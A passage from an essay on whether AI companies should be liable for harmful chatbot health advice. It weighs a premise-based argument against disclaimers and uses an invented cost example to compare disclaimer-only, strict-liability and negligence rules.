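2. They earn money or valuable data from that use.
3. They know that many users will ignore a general warning.
4. They can reduce errors more easily than users can detect them.
5. Therefore, they shouldn't be able to transfer the cost of errors to users with a disclaimer.

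ChatGPT Health is good evidence for the first premise, and Winters alleges that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT for medical advice. The experiments support the third. The fourth is true of a wrong drug dose, which software can compare with a reference, but less true of facts only the user knows. Even if all four are true, it doesn't follow that a company should pay for errors it couldn't reasonably have prevented.

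Each side is partly right, as an invented example shows. Suppose an assistant gives a million health answers a year, and 1,000 of them each cause $5,000 of harm despite a disclaimer. A content check would cost $1 million and prevent 800 of those injuries, saving users $4 million. The company earns $1.5 million from health answers, and each of the 999,000 harmless answers is worth $10 to the user.

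If the disclaimer removes all liability, the company saves $1 million by not installing the check, and users suffer $4 million of avoidable harm. If the company must pay for every injury, it loses money even with the check, because the check and the remaining 200 injuries cost it $2 million. It would then stop answering health questions, and users would lose answers worth almost $10 million.

If the company is liable only when it fails to take reasonable care, it installs the check and still makes $500,000. Users bear the remaining $1 million of harm but keep the useful answers. On these figures, the negligence rule is clearly the best of the three. A disclaimer would count as one of the company's precautions, but the company would still have to take the others. The rule works only if a court can tell what reasonable care requires, and Walters lost on that issue because he gave the judge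 no evidence of what it required.
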